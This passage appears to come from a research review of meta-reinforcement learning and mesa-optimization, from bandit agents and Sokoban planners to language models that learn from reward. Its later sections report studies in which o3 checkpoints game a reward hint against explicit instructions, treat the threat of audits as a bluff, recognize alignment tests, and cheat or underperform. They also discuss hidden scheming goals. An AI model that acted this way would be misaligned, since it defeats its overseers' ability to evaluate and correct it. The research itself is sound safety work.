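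AdA gets several attempts at a task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after each attempt, but the agent's memory carries over. In training, AdA had between one and six attempts per task. The outer loop ran for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks, and an automatic curriculum favoured tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. The memory is a transformer with access to about 1,800 past steps. When the team replaced it with a plain recurrent network, keeping the total size the same, the agent failed to adapt.

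Extra attempts raised AdA's score on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks. It kept improving up to 13 attempts, more than twice as many as it ever had in training. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA and human players both improved with practice, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as theirs. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the comparison is better evidence of how fast AdA improves than of who plays better. AdA couldn't solve one task that required using one object to move another, a situation that rarely came up in training.

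AdA's early attempts look like experiments. It tries different pairs of objects until one works, then repeats the solution more efficiently. The team calls this "hypothesis-driven exploration", but a learned habit of trying untested pairs would look much the same. The outer loop also trained AdA to predict rewards and values up to four steps ahead, so the network has some of what planning requires. Rising scores can't show whether it uses those predictions to compare actions.

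AdA's inputs include a description of the goal as well as its last reward, so it doesn't have to infer the goal from rewards. It still has to learn the rules, but it can often do so by observing what happens to the objects. AdA is therefore good evidence of adaptation, but the bandit networks are better evidence of learning from reward.

In AdA's training, the described goal and the reward always agreed. An experimenter could test which one guides the agent by describing one goal and rewarding another. An agent guided by the description would keep pursuing the described goal, while an agent guided by reward would switch after a few attempts. Hubinger's side-channel test would work better this way than with a bandit, because AdA can see whether it has reached the described goal.

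### Gradient descent inside a transformer

The clearest case of a learning rule inside a trained network comes from networks trained without reward. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the next item in a sequence. In the simplest version, a hidden linear rule turns each item into the next. The rule changes from sequence to sequence, so the network has to infer the current one from the items so far.

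If the items are plain numbers, the rule is a single multiplier Φ. A natural way to judge a guess at Φ is by its squared error on the pairs of neighbours seen so far:

L(Φ) = ½ Σᵢ (sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ)²

Gradient descent starts from some guess Φ₀ and moves it a little in the direction that reduces L. With step size η, one step gives

Φ₁ = Φ₀ + η Σᵢ (sᵢ₊₁ − Φ₀sᵢ) sᵢ

The prediction for the item that follows the current item s is then

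Φ₁s = Φ₀s + η Σᵢ (sᵢ₊₁ − Φ₀sᵢ)(sᵢs)

An attention layer, the main component of a transformer, can compute this last line directly. Such a layer updates the current item by adding a weighted sum of contributions from earlier ones, and the weights depend on how well each earlier item matches the current one. Here the contribution of an earlier pair is the error that the old guess made on it, and the weight is the product sᵢs. (The match is exact only for linear attention, a simplified kind.)

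Suppose the sequence so far is 8, 4, 2, the first guess is Φ₀ = 0, and η is 0.01. The pair (8, 4) contributes an error of 4 with weight 8 × 2 = 16, and the pair (4, 2) contributes an error of 2 with weight 4 × 2 = 8. The weighted errors sum to 64 + 16 = 80, and multiplying by η gives the layer's prediction, 0.8. One step of gradient descent gives the same answer. It moves the multiplier, which exists only in the activations, from 0 to 0.4, and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Further steps would bring the prediction closer to the correct continuation, 1.

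This construction shows that a transformer can run gradient descent, but not that training produces one that does. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore examined trained networks. In a network with one linear attention layer, the weights matched the formula almost exactly, and the pattern was visible on inspection. Training had also set the step size and the starting guess. The result is a version of MAML in which the gradient step takes place in the activations and was not written by a human.

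For larger networks the evidence is less direct. In a standard transformer with seven attention layers, the prediction error fell with longer sequences almost exactly as it does for seven steps of a related, hand-derived algorithm. Linear probes, which are simple formulas trained to read a quantity from a network's activations, also predicted the next item more accurately from layer to layer, as expected if each layer improves the guess. Other procedures that gradually approach the best-fitting rule could produce similar results.

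Training does not always lead a model to learn gradient descent. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a single linear attention layer will learn it under a certain condition, and that in general the layer won't perform ordinary gradient descent when the condition fails. The proof covers only this one-layer case.

Von Oswald and colleagues call the learned procedure a mesa-optimizer, and its mesa-objective is L. It is hard to see how this objective could do any harm, because it measures how well a multiplier fits numbers the network has already received, and the network can't improve its score by changing anything outside itself. The mesa-objective is also nearly the same as the base objective, the squared error of the network's predictions. The network was trained without reward and has no actions to choose.

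Even so, the learned objective can be wrong for a new task. The researchers gave their trained transformers a list of questions and answers in the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, where each y depends on the x before it. The transformers learned from the examples, but they also used y₁ to help predict x₂, because in training every item had helped to predict the next. At first this made their predictions slightly worse as the list grew. Carrying the learned objective over to this task did no harm beyond some bad predictions.

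It is debatable whether the 2019 definition covers this case, because these networks compute only the direction that lowers L and never represent L explicitly. Taking a single step from a fixed starting guess is also very different from comparing alternatives.

### A box-pushing agent that uses extra time

The best evidence of learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a warehouse onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network could learn to plan in Sokoban without a built-in planning mechanism. They cited the 2018 theory of the prefrontal cortex as earlier support for the idea.

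Their network, DRC, has three stacked recurrent layers with a grid-shaped memory that has a place for every square of the board. It runs through the stack three times before each move. The outer loop is an ordinary model-free actor-critic method, similar to the one that trained Wang's bandit networks. After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99% of new levels. A large feedforward network solved 96%, and a network designed to simulate future moves solved 84%.

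Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone. They expected a planner to handle new situations, learn from limited data, and do better with more time to think, and DRC did all three. The last test blocks the agent's moves for a few steps at the start so that the network can process the same picture repeatedly. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) repeated this test on their own network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, and six extra steps let it solve 4.7% more levels. The gain was largest on levels with long solutions. On levels that the network could solve only with the extra steps, its attempts without them pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early on average.

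The agent had also found a way to get this time for itself. At the start of a level, it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although each step lowered its score by 0.1 points. Forcing it to wait for six steps removed about 75% of these early circles. The researchers also replaced 13,702 circles with pauses of the same length, and in at least 60% of cases the agent then followed the same route as before for 30 steps or more.

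This shows that the network does useful computation over several steps before it moves. But any slow computation benefits from extra time, and Taufeeque and colleagues said they couldn't rule out a heuristic that takes many steps to run.

### Reading and changing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They trained linear probes to predict, for every square of the board, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which a box will next leave it. Either prediction can be "never".

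A probe that saw only the 32 memory values for a square predicted both far better than a probe that saw the raw board. When drawn as arrows, its predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes developed over the first few moves, growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, a short route appeared first, turned out to be blocked, and was replaced by a longer one. If the agent had to wait, the arrows predicted its later actions more and more accurately.

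The researchers then changed the network's plan. They built levels with a short and a long route and added the probe's vectors to its memory, marking the short route as "never" and the start of the long one with the right direction. The network, which normally takes the short route, now took the long one. The table shows how often this worked when they altered each of the three layers.

| What has two routes | Probe's vectors | Random vectors of similar size |
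|---|---|---|
| The agent | 90% to 99% | 28% to 34% |
| A box | 56% to 81% | 4% to 32% |

Random vectors sometimes work too, though much less often, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the network. The plan clearly influences the agent's actions.

The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, since it consists mostly of examples in which a bad route disappears. Taufeeque and colleagues had used similar probes in 2024 and were more cautious. They could redirect boxes, but they did not find rival plans held at the same time or values that decided between them. They concluded that the network certainly represents a plan, but that the probes provide very little evidence of search. This result did not bear out the original hypothesis. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a talk from early in the project, Garriga-Alonso, one of the researchers, had presented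 the work as an empirical test for mesa-optimizers and expected to find candidate plans, each with an evaluation.

### How the plan grows

A year later, the same group explained much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They didn't need probes, because 59 of the 96 grids, or channels, in the network's memory directly store planned movements. A high value on a square of a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes over the same square at different times. Erasing what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

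The plan develops through the weights that connect each square to its neighbours:

1. Weights that read the picture switch on a few squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. Other weights extend each path by a square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. They favour straight lines and turn when the way ahead is blocked.
3. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another path can grow instead.
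4. Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

The researchers tested these steps by disrupting them. In one level, they changed the negative values at a wall to positive ones, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. In another level, which had two equally good routes, they cut the connections between "down" and "right", and both routes stayed active. They found the same main components in four more networks trained from different random starting weights.

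The weights for extending a path contain part of a transition model, because they encode where each push would take a box. The outer loop's objective did not specify such a model. Understanding these weights also let people predict how to change the network, which is a better test of that understanding. On a zig-zag level larger than 15 by 15 squares, the path signal fades before it reaches the box. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the network solve the level at sizes up to 25 by 25, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

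The researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the network's channels. They also don't know what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the whole plan.

### Does the Sokoban agent have an objective?

Taufeeque and colleagues say that "agentic mesa-optimizers" exist and that their work settles the question. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, slides for the 2026 ICLR conference, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues also call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer", but they describe its objective more carefully, as "sort of a value function".

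There is a good case that the network is searching, because it builds paths that it may not use, drops those that fail, and settles on one before acting. In Demski's terms, this is much closer to mesa-search than to mesa-control. The network has no separate list of complete plans to compare, but some ordinary search programs don't either. For example, a program can find the shortest way through a maze by spreading outward one square at a time until it reaches the exit, without scoring a whole route.

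The objective is harder to identify. The researchers' candidate for a value function is the strength of the path signals. Targets add positive values to these signals, obstacles add negative ones, and the stronger signal prevails. But the signal strengths also store the plan, and they don't include the penalty for each step. The network usually chooses short paths only because they connect sooner.

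To show this, the researchers planted two unfinished paths in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one, even though its six extra pushes lowered the score by 0.6 points. When the longer path had three squares to go and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one.

They read this as a small difference between the learned value function and the training reward. It could equally be a flaw in the search. A program designed to find the shortest route, but which accepts the first one it completes, will also choose a long route if someone gives that route a head start. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a measure of success inside the network that is separate from its path-finding procedure, and nobody has identified one. Like every actor-critic network, this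 one outputs an estimate of its future reward, but Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably computes this by counting the active squares in its plan. If so, the estimate is made after the plan is finished and can't explain how the network chose it.

The network does represent where the boxes should go. It detects a target by a red pixel, and its weights start a path from there. This resembles the maze with red doors, because red pixels and targets always appeared together in training. The network would presumably plan a route to a useless square painted exactly that red.

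### Reward learning and search in different systems

The systems compare as follows, leaving aside language models, some of which can also improve from rewards in their input.

| System | Adapts with fixed weights? | Procedure found inside | Objective inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent bandit agents | Yes, from reward | Belief states in small cases, but no search | Not established |
| AdA | Yes, though the role of reward is unclear | Not established | Receives a goal as input; how it uses the goal is unknown |
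| Sequence-predicting transformers | Yes, from the sequence itself | Gradient descent, nearly exact in the one-layer case | Squared prediction error, implicit in the learning rule |
| Sokoban agent | Its plan improves with time, but it has no reward input | Search for paths from both ends | Target locations and a rough value signal |

None of the systems examined here both learns from reward in its activations and searches toward an objective that researchers have found inside it. The evidence for these two parts of the concern comes from different agents. Bandit agents show that the outer loop can produce a network that learns from reward, and the Sokoban agent shows that it can produce one that searches. The 2026 presentation describes the same Sokoban agent, so it doesn't change this.

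The split isn't surprising, since each task rewarded only learning or only planning. A bandit player has to learn which arms give the most reward, but it doesn't need to plan ahead. In Sokoban, the network can see everything it needs from the start and the goal is the same in every level, so it would gain nothing from learning during a level what earns reward.

Similar training methods produced both kinds of agent, so a suitable task might well produce a network with both abilities. It is less certain how far the Sokoban result generalizes. DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, which makes it easy to extend a path square by square, and Taufeeque and colleagues warn that other architectures may learn a different algorithm. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a feedforward network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, though they call the feedforward evidence preliminary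 in their slides. They consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

A modest change to Sokoban could let researchers study a learned learning rule and search in the same agent. Each level would have red and blue targets, but only one colour would earn a reward, and that colour would change at random from trial to trial. The agent would receive its last reward as an input and keep its memory over several levels. To do well, it would have to learn from the reward which colour to pursue, then plan routes to targets of that colour. Researchers already know how a path appears in this kind of memory, so they could check whether new paths start at the other colour once the rewards change. They could also feed the agent a false reward and test directly whether the search switches to targets of the other colour.

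## 2024 to 2026: language models that learn from reward and reason about it

The 2016 agents started from random weights and learned only from reward. A large language model trains on an enormous amount of text before anyone rewards it, and some of that text is about rewards, exams and graders. It can use rewards in its input to improve at a task, even if nobody trained it to do so. Unlike the bandit networks, it can also write down a guess about how someone will score its answer.

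### A transcript in place of a recurrent memory

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it, which is its context. To let it play the two-lever machine, a program can write every pull and payoff into the context and ask for the next pull. The model then chooses according to

aₜ ~ π_W( · | instructions, a₁, r₁, …, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)

where the weights W again stay fixed. An RL² network has to compress this history into its hidden state. A transformer can look back at each earlier pull directly, until the transcript outgrows the maximum length that the model can read.

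*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes in-context reinforcement learning in nearly the same terms as the 2016 papers. The model plays several episodes of one task, the environment resets after each, and the whole transcript stays in the context. Any rule that turns transcripts into action probabilities counts as a learning algorithm, even "always pull left", so the definition is useful only with a measure of improvement, such as regret over the episodes.

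The bigger change is in the outer loop. For RL² it raised the return, whereas pretraining lowers the prediction loss

−Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

on text that other people wrote. A payoff in that text is one more clue about what comes next. Suppose a transcript shows a gambler who always goes back to the lever that has paid least. The best prediction is that the gambler will do it again, while an RL² network with the same history would choose the other lever. Pretraining can therefore teach a model how rewards affect people's choices without making the model itself favour rewarding actions. Later training or a suitable prompt may put that knowledge to use.

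### Learning from "correct" and "incorrect"

Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, tested language models that had not been trained to learn from rewards in context. In one task, the model reads a bank customer's question and picks one of 77 categories. The program then adds to the context the question, the model's answer and a note on whether the answer was correct, but never gives the right category.

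The models learned well only when the program deleted wrong answers from the context. The most stable version also made a new random selection from the remaining attempts for each question, including each attempt with a probability of 10%, because a varied context leads to more varied guesses. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, went from 6.2% to 72.2% correct on the banking questions.

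When Monea and colleagues removed or inverted the feedback, almost all of the improvement disappeared, so the models weren't just getting used to the type of question. They also replaced the category names with meaningless labels. On a task with 150 categories, Llama 3.1 8B still improved from 0.8% to 27.6%, but it didn't improve without feedback.

Wrong guesses did harm here, perhaps because the models tended to repeat answers from their context even when the feedback marked them wrong. A learner could have ignored its wrong guesses and lost little. If all 77 categories are equally likely, a correct guess provides log₂ 77 ≈ 6.3 bits of information and a wrong one only log₂(77/76) ≈ 0.02 bits. On the two-lever machine, where a pull that pays nothing is as informative as one that pays a coin, the same trouble with failures would be a serious weakness.

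Deleting the failures also moves part of the learning rule out of the network. The model has to find correct answers by guessing, but then only has to learn from correct examples, which language models could already do. It doesn't need to represent reward, since every attempt it sees has the same reward.

### Numerical rewards in the prompt

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, kept failed attempts in the context and used numbers as rewards. They trace this line of work back to the 2016 papers. In their first task, GPT-4.1 had to make 24 from four given numbers using basic arithmetic. A second copy of the model rated each step from 0 to 3 according to how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24. The program added the solution and its ratings, labelled "Reward", to the context and asked for another attempt. The instructions alternated between asking for something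 new and asking for the best answer based on the highest-rewarded attempts.

This method solved 90% of 100 problems at least once within 50 attempts. Independent sampling, with a perfect checker to pick out any correct answer, solved 49%. Reflexion, in which the model writes comments on its own mistakes, solved 44%. When GPT-4.1 could decide whether to explore, it solved 84%.

Performance dropped when Song and colleagues set all rewards to 0 or kept only the last three attempts. Asking for new answers without showing rewards also worked much worse, so variety alone didn't explain the gain. In another model, Qwen3-32B, 597 of the 2,048 attention heads they examined gave significantly more or less attention to highly rewarded responses, about six times as many as expected by chance.

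In the number game, the same model produced the ratings, so the rewards added no outside information. They could still help because judging a half-finished solution is easier than finding one. Another test gives better evidence of learning from reward. The model wrote abstracts for papers published after its training data ended, and its only feedback was a score for overlap with the real abstract. It kept improving over 200 rounds, while repeated sampling and Reflexion soon levelled off.

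Song and colleagues conclude that the model maximizes reward within its context, much as a reinforcement learning algorithm does. This is a reasonable description of the model's ability, but the results reveal little about its goals, because the prompt labelled the numbers as rewards and asked for answers based on the best-rewarded attempts. A model that simply follows instructions would do the same.

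### A learning signal inside Llama

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for the learning rule itself. Many reinforcement learning algorithms adjust their estimates by the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γ maxₐ Q(s′, a) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the estimated future reward for taking action a in situation s, and s′ is the situation that follows. Suppose an agent expects no reward from going left, then goes left and reaches a room where its best option has an estimated value of 10. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 9 − 0 = 9. The agent can therefore raise its estimate for going left before it receives any reward.

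The first task was a simplified, deterministic two-step task. Llama 3 70B chose left or right to enter one of two states, received no reward, and then chose again for a reward. It played 30 episodes in each of 100 runs, with random choices in the first seven episodes. The 70B model earned clearly more than random choices would, while the 8B version did not. An algorithm that learns from temporal-difference errors fitted the 70B model's choices better than one that uses only immediate rewards.

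Demircan and colleagues examined Llama's activations with sparse autoencoders, small networks that express the activations as a combination of a few features that are hopefully easier to interpret. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the algorithm's error. Setting it to zero made Llama earn less reward and act less like the algorithm. Setting the least correlated feature in the same layer to zero did not make Llama act less like the algorithm.

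This is stronger evidence than a value estimate in one of the 2016 networks, because A2C trains a network to output such an estimate, while nobody trained Llama to compute temporal-difference errors. The evidence from Llama is still less complete than the evidence for gradient steps in one-layer transformers, because a correlated feature doesn't reveal the whole update, whereas the transformers' weights matched a formula for it.

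It also doesn't show that Llama wants reward. In a second experiment, Llama predicted the moves of other agents that were learning to cross a grid. It predicted them better when the transcript contained the real rewards instead of random ones, and similar features contributed to this even though the rewards were the other agents' and not Llama's. In a third task, Llama predicted the next stop on a random walk through a network of connected points. This task had no rewards, but the researchers again found features that resembled temporal-difference errors, so the same kind of calculation can help predict what comes next.

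### Training language agents across attempts

Pretraining gave these models their ability to learn. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) added an outer loop like that of RL². Their method, LaMer, gives a language model up to three attempts at one task and ends the trial when an attempt succeeds. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the next attempt starts from the same position with the earlier attempts and reflections in the context.

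An action in attempt n gets credit for

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ + Σₘ₍ₘ>ₙ₎ γᵐ⁻ⁿ g₀⁽ᵐ⁾

where gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the return from that action to the end of its own attempt, g₀⁽ᵐ⁾ is the full return of a later attempt m, and γ is 0.6 by default. A click that loses a game can therefore still gain credit if it helps to win the next one.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in this way and compared the results with those of four ordinary reinforcement learning methods, using the same number of attempts for each weight update. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by LaMer and by the best of the four.

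| Task | Training | First attempt | Within two | Within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Ordinary | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | Ordinary | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Online shopping | Ordinary | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Online shopping | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

(The paper's abstract swaps the gains on MineSweeper and shopping.)

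On MineSweeper, LaMer does worse than ordinary training on the first attempt and much better on later ones. Its objective rewards this pattern. If a success counts as 1 and each earlier failure multiplies it by 0.6, LaMer earns 0.441 + 0.6 × 0.223 + 0.36 × 0.080 ≈ 0.60 per game, compared with 0.54 for ordinary training. The pattern resembles the eleven-armed bandit, where the network gave up a payoff to find the best arm. But the low first score could also mean that the model is simply worse at single games, and the objective still rewards a success on the first attempt most.

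Sokoban needs a different explanation because the whole puzzle is visible from the start, so a failed attempt reveals no hidden facts. The extra attempts may help mainly by giving the model more time to work on the puzzle, just as waiting helped the box-pushing network.

In Sokoban, the model solved 56.4% of puzzles within three attempts when its context held only its reflections on earlier attempts, and 34.8% when it held only the attempts themselves. Part of this inner learner's memory is therefore text that people can read, unlike the hidden state of a recurrent network. The reflections may be inaccurate, though, because LaMer trains them on the reward of the next attempt. This training would reinforce a false account of what went wrong if it led to a better result.

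The trained model also did better on kinds of task that neither model had practised. After training on four types of household chore in a text world, it solved 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% after ordinary training. However, attempts have to run one after another, so training took about twice as long.

*MAGE* (2026) extends the approach to games against a pool of opponents. The agent plays several episodes against the same opponent and writes reflections between them. The outer loop uses only the reward from the last episode, so the agent can treat earlier episodes as practice without being penalized for losing them.

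### Models that reason about their graders

LaMer's agent can see how its last attempt went. In much of the reinforcement learning that companies use for reasoning models, only the outer loop receives the score, and only after the model has finished its answer. While answering, the model can take the score into account only by guessing what the grader will reward.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found that such guesses became more common during the training of o3, an OpenAI model that writes out a chain of thought before it answers. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario. They compared checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before safety training.

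The share of responses to alignment tests in which the model wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training didn't include alignment tasks. That share stayed at zero on capability tests, but metagaming in the broader sense increased on both. In one test, the model wrote more and more about evaluation as training went on when the researchers told it that a high score would block its deployment, but not when they told it that a low score would. Longer chains of thought don't explain the rise in metagaming either, since it also occurred where their length stayed about the same.

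Safety training had mixed effects. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of responses and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test for deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't know whether the model's motives improved in the first test or it stopped writing down its guesses.

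### An odd number for a reward

Chains of thought about oversight are long and hard to interpret. A follow-up post from March 2026, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, reduces the problem to a single choice of which number to output. The instructions call for one thing, but a stray field in the prompt suggests that an odd number will earn reward. The post calls the share of odd answers the gaming rate.

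The late checkpoint from o3's capabilities training had a higher gaming rate than both an early checkpoint and the production version of o3. That order held when the researchers reworded the instructions, although the wording had a large effect on the rates. When they renamed the field "cost" or "loss", the model didn't follow the hint, so it wasn't simply copying whatever stood out. With "score" or "grade", gaming increased over training, as it did with "reward".

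In another version the hint was written in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. The code prints "reward = value % 2", which gives a reward of 1 for odd values and 0 for even ones. The late checkpoint worked this out in its chain of thought and followed the hint.

The model might instead have been confused about what the user wanted, so the researchers added increasingly emphatic statements that they didn't want it to use the hint and that doing so would be misaligned. The late checkpoint still used the hint some of the time. It also did so when the prompt said that nearly every answer would be audited, or that a human would read its reasoning if it broke the instructions. In some of these cases, its chain of thought treated the threat of review as a bluff.

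The researchers warn against taking such results at face value, because a model that reads "odd numbers earn reward" may not believe it. This model repeatedly considered nearly every possible interpretation. The experiment measures which interpretation the model leans towards and how this changes with training.

Models also reason about graders in ordinary use, though rarely. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of replies.

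### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues avoided the problem of disbelief by changing the model's beliefs before the test. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they trained copies of a model on invented articles and textbook passages about what graders reward. This resembles Hubinger's side-channel test, except that it uses a belief stored in the weights instead of a number in the input.

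Changing a model's beliefs about what graders prefer isn't enough on its own to show whether it is trying to please them. Suppose the articles claim that graders prefer Python list comprehensions to for-loops. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like them too. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), calls the second possibility belief transfer. The bandit player's display was ambiguous in the same way.

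The solution is to set the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and the developers prefer loops, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions in the first copy) − (rate in the second)

If the first copy writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows its developers would have a negative gap. A general tendency to write comprehensions would raise both rates and so have little effect on the gap.

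o3's preference for the grader over other authorities tended to grow during capabilities training, while its preferences among the others stayed small and fairly flat. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more than the early one's on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then needs that tool to finish its task. Whether it kept the promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or completion.

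Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tasks. This version had a mean gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. Three other models had each been trained to flatter either the user, the grader or the developers, and on short programming tasks each sided with the party it had been trained to flatter. So the method seems to detect whom a model is trying to please, at least in coding style.

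*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* discusses writing a belief about the grader directly into the chain of thought and letting the model continue from there. This alternative takes fewer resources, but it would miss any reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

### Reward as an end or as a means

A model that sides with its grader might want reward for its own sake, or might be deceptively aligned and seek reward only to protect another goal. The grader gap does not distinguish between the two, as Højmark and colleagues acknowledge. The difference matters because the second kind could behave well throughout training and pursue its other goal later.

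Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that this pair of options is too narrow. Training favours whatever makes a pattern of behaviour survive, and reward on the current task is only one candidate. A model could instead want each of its actions to be reinforced, or want developers to deploy it, regardless of its reward. The case for these goals is the same as for reward-seeking, namely that they are simple, fit nearly all of training, and lead to high-scoring behaviour more directly than an unrelated aim would. The risks differ, because a model that wants to be deployed has reason to consider its reputation beyond the current task.

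A commenter questioned whether wanting to do well on tests is a likely goal just because it is a simple one. The goal only helps if it saves the network from learning many separate habits. If the network must still learn nearly everything about how to do well, the goal makes up a tiny part of its policy, and a collection of habits is just as likely. *Physics of RL* describes the extreme case, a model that memorizes a table of good actions for every training environment and never represents reward. o3 reasons explicitly about reward, so a pure table is implausible for that model, but it could still have a mixture of habits, one of which is to look for the grader.

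Another commenter thought it would be unnatural for a model to focus on "deployment", because the boundary between training and use is blurred. The commenter expected models to reason instead about which oversight applies to them and what power it has. Even a well-intentioned model would find this information somewhat useful.

The post on odd numbers led to a dispute about which of these accounts fits o3. One participant thought the crude gaming pointed to a model that wants reward on the current task, because a schemer, meaning a model that hides a long-term goal, would be foolish to reveal itself over something so small. One of the researchers disagreed, arguing that a schemer would risk little because developers don't retrain a model from scratch for choosing the wrong number. The researcher added that after a long period in which chasing reward had always worked, a schemer might keep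 doing it out of habit, without thinking about its long-term goal each time.

The researcher concluded that "we can't tell what it is". Asking the model directly doesn't help, because almost any question about reward sets off pages of reasoning about what the questioner wants to hear. The researcher doubted that this model was secretly pursuing a long-term goal, but only because it wasn't capable enough at long tasks.

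They also disagreed about the production model. The first participant believed that safety training had removed the gaming mostly for good reasons. The researcher replied that o3 still cheats in ordinary use and behaves better partly because it recognizes tests. The researcher's view seems safer, since the earlier work had shown that recognizing a test changed how often o3 misbehaved.

### Where the comparison with RL² holds

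LaMer is close to RL² with a language model as the network. Like an RL² agent, it can give up reward in an early attempt without pursuing reward beyond the period that training scores. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* distinguishes models that pursue reward only within that period from models that pursue it for all copies of themselves. In that paper's terms, LaMer's whole trial is a single episode.

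In the odd-number experiment, the model makes one choice and receives no reward, so it cannot learn from reward in its context. The experiment instead tests whether the model acts on a written claim about reward, which the bandit networks could not have understood. The early and late checkpoints behave differently because the outer loop changed the weights.

Meta-RL may still help to explain why the late checkpoint reasons so much about graders. The grader is often hidden and varies between tasks, which favours an inner learner. One programming task may be graded by hidden tests, and another by a model that judges how the answer reads. If a task contains clues about its grader, a network that picks them up will score higher, just as a bandit player does by working out which lever gives the most reward. Nobody has shown that o3's habit arose this way, but it offers an answer to Turner's question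 of why training would strengthen thoughts about reward rather than thoughts about the blue walls of the room.

A model might work out what a grader rewards for different reasons. A model with the goal of helping the user might treat the grader as evidence of what the user wants, as a bandit player might treat the number on the display as evidence of coins. This innocent explanation is less plausible for the late checkpoint, which sometimes followed the hint even though the instructions stated what the user wanted. It can't be fully ruled out, because the model sometimes concluded in its reasoning that the developers had intended it to exploit the hint.
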